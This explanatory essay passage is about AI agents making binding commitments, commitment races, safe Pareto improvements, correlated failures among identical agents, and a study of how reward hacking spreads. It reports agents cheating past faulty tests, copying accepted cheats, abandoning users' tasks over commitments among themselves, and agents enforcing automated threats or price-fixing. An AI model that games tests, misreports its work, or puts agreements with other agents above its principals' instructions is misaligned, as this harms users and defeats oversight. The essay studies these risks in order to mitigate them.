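Commitments can also harm the other party to a negotiation. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Even a price of $16,001 would cost the buyer $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to them. If the seller can see the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller has to accept.

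An AI agent could commit to a maximum price without a bet. Schelling notes that a buying agent has the same advantage if its board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again in time to change the limit. A spending limit in an AI agent's software protects its principal from overspending, and if the other side can verify the limit, it also serves as a final offer.

Binding commitments give people a reason to want stubborn assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) gives the example of Rita and Robert, who disagree about something such as which restaurant to visit. If Rita's assistant commits her first, Robert has to go along with her choice or do without her company. The assistants that serve their users best will therefore be those that "commit the fastest and the hardest". Over time, Robert may trust Rita less.

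A threat, like a promise, needs commitment because the agent may later prefer not to carry it out. Suppose a supplier's agent threatens to end all deliveries unless the shop pays double. Ending deliveries would hurt the supplier too, so the shop may not believe the threat. A program that automatically ends deliveries if the shop refuses makes the threat believable. If the shop then agrees to pay, the supplier avoids the harm of ending deliveries.

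Being unable to make commitments can protect an agent. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. Because voters can't prove how they voted, they can't sell their votes, and nobody can reliably force them to vote a certain way. Refusing to give in to threats can also help, but only if the other side learns of the refusal before it commits to the threat. Once an automatic threat is in place, refusing to give in triggers it.

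### Races to commit

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post and are bound by their offers once they sign them. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may be bound to different prices and unable to trade.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could get into similar races with much higher stakes. They would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing earlier. In one example, two systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much. One treats anything above the Nash bargaining solution as too much, while the other uses a different standard of fairness. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and is already committed to fighting.

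People rarely carry out devastating threats, but Kokotajlo argues that software can bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and may have less reason to care about its reputation. The argument is about agents that consider only future consequences, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The risk is plausible, but experiments haven't demonstrated it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in a research agenda published in April 2026. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either finds out.

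Two agents could make their commitments conditional, so that each drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an agent that will back down in a clash gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment. A compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding has a similar weakness, because each side may wait for the other to give way. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) offered another proposal in April 2025. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument.

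### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree to make a clash less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way they bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For instance, two agents could agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this unprompted, because swerving always gives them more. But 8 is the highest combined payoff in the game, and the first player could share it.

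The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" as symbols, without acting on them directly. They also bind themselves in advance to what they will do after each pair of choices. The table gives the first player's payoff first.

| Symbols chosen | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. |
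| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3. |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5. |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays it 4. |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This makes a crash less harmful without making daring more attractive. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. If the players choose as they would have in the original game, neither can lose from the change, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

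The guarantee depends on that condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents expecting a milder conflict may make higher demands from the start, much as insured people may take more risks. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, or find that a hasty earlier commitment rules it out. The improvement is safe only for the players, so two sellers could use the same method to settle a dispute over how to divide a market in which they overcharge customers.

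### Copies that fail together

Agents can also do harm together without agreeing to anything. If 100 independent agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake, on average one will make it. If all 100 are copies that always choose alike, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all will. The average is the same, but a marketplace that can cope with one failed delivery may not survive 100.

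Anthropic found this uniformity in much more than the identical branch names and the flood of job requests. In a writing workshop, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects failed in similar ways. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

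Similarity can help agents cooperate, as in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, but it also removes the variety that limits the effects of a mistake. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly because they will have different information and come from different companies. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practices, but a forum can also spread bad ones.

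### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this danger, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. The table gives results from five experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

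| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

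Agents seem to have taken the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission to cheat. In another comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied rejected cheats. A teammate's cheat also showed them a method that worked, while every honest attempt failed.

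Vaid then placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unmarked code from six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. In a separate test, however, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat again in the same conversation.

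The results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's maker is a poor predictor of its behavior.

Contracts that pay automatically carry the same risk. If an agent finds a way to meet the written terms without doing the job, each payment shows other agents that the method works. Vaid recommends checking work against hidden tests and getting warnings to the team before the work is accepted.

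### When an agent should break an agreement

An agent is sometimes right to break its word. A better offer doesn't justify this, since a price for leaving already covers efficient breach. The harder cases are those in which the principal withdraws the agent's authority or keeping the agreement would harm someone outside it.

Suppose a shop's agent has promised to pay for Wednesday's delivery, but on Tuesday the owner tells it to stop all purchases. The agent should stop. If a contract with another agent could override the owner's instructions, the owner would lose control of the agent as soon as it signed one. Anthropic warns that autonomy brings benefits but reduces oversight and an agent's willingness to accept correction. In its experiment with conflicting instructions, the losing agents gave up their users' tasks because of a commitment they had made among themselves.

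The supplier has still relied on the promise, so the shop shouldn't escape the cost by switching off its agent. If it could, it could withdraw authority whenever it found a cheaper part, and its agent's promises would be worth little. The contract can let the shop stop its agent at any time but require the shop to compensate the supplier, perhaps from a deposit. The contract should also cover notice and unfinished work. For instance, a travel agent that stops halfway may need to recover a passport and cancel bookings. Ye and Tan's contracts already allow cancellation from outside, but someone still has to decide who pays for it.

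Agreements that harm third parties call for different terms. If two suppliers' agents have fixed a price, a charge for leaving would help hold the cartel together, so either should be able to leave for free. Competition authorities often go further and give lenient treatment to the first member that reports a cartel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research that proposes similar rules for AI agents.

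Other cases are less clear. Suppose the supplier's agent learns that the parts the shop will fit to car brakes may be defective. It should hold back the delivery. But a supplier with a better offer could invent a defect to get out of the contract. Schelling observes that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less credible, and the same is true of a promise. The contract could therefore name the kinds of harm that justify stopping, require evidence, and appoint someone independent to judge that evidence. Until that person decides, the agent would suspend the delivery rather than cancel it, and tell the shop why.

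The parties have little reason to write terms that protect outsiders, least of all when the outsiders are paying for the agreement. Somebody else may have to require them. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three settings according to who could do so:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. It can change their instructions or stop them all.
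- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. A marketplace could refuse agents whose contracts have no stopping clause, and fine those that fix prices.
- In open environments, no central authority exists. Controls depend on public infrastructure, such as standards for identifying agents, and on collective action.

A firm has less control in each successive setting. In an open environment, it can still switch off its own agent, but it can't stop an automatic payment or threat that the agent has already set up with someone else unless the terms allow it.
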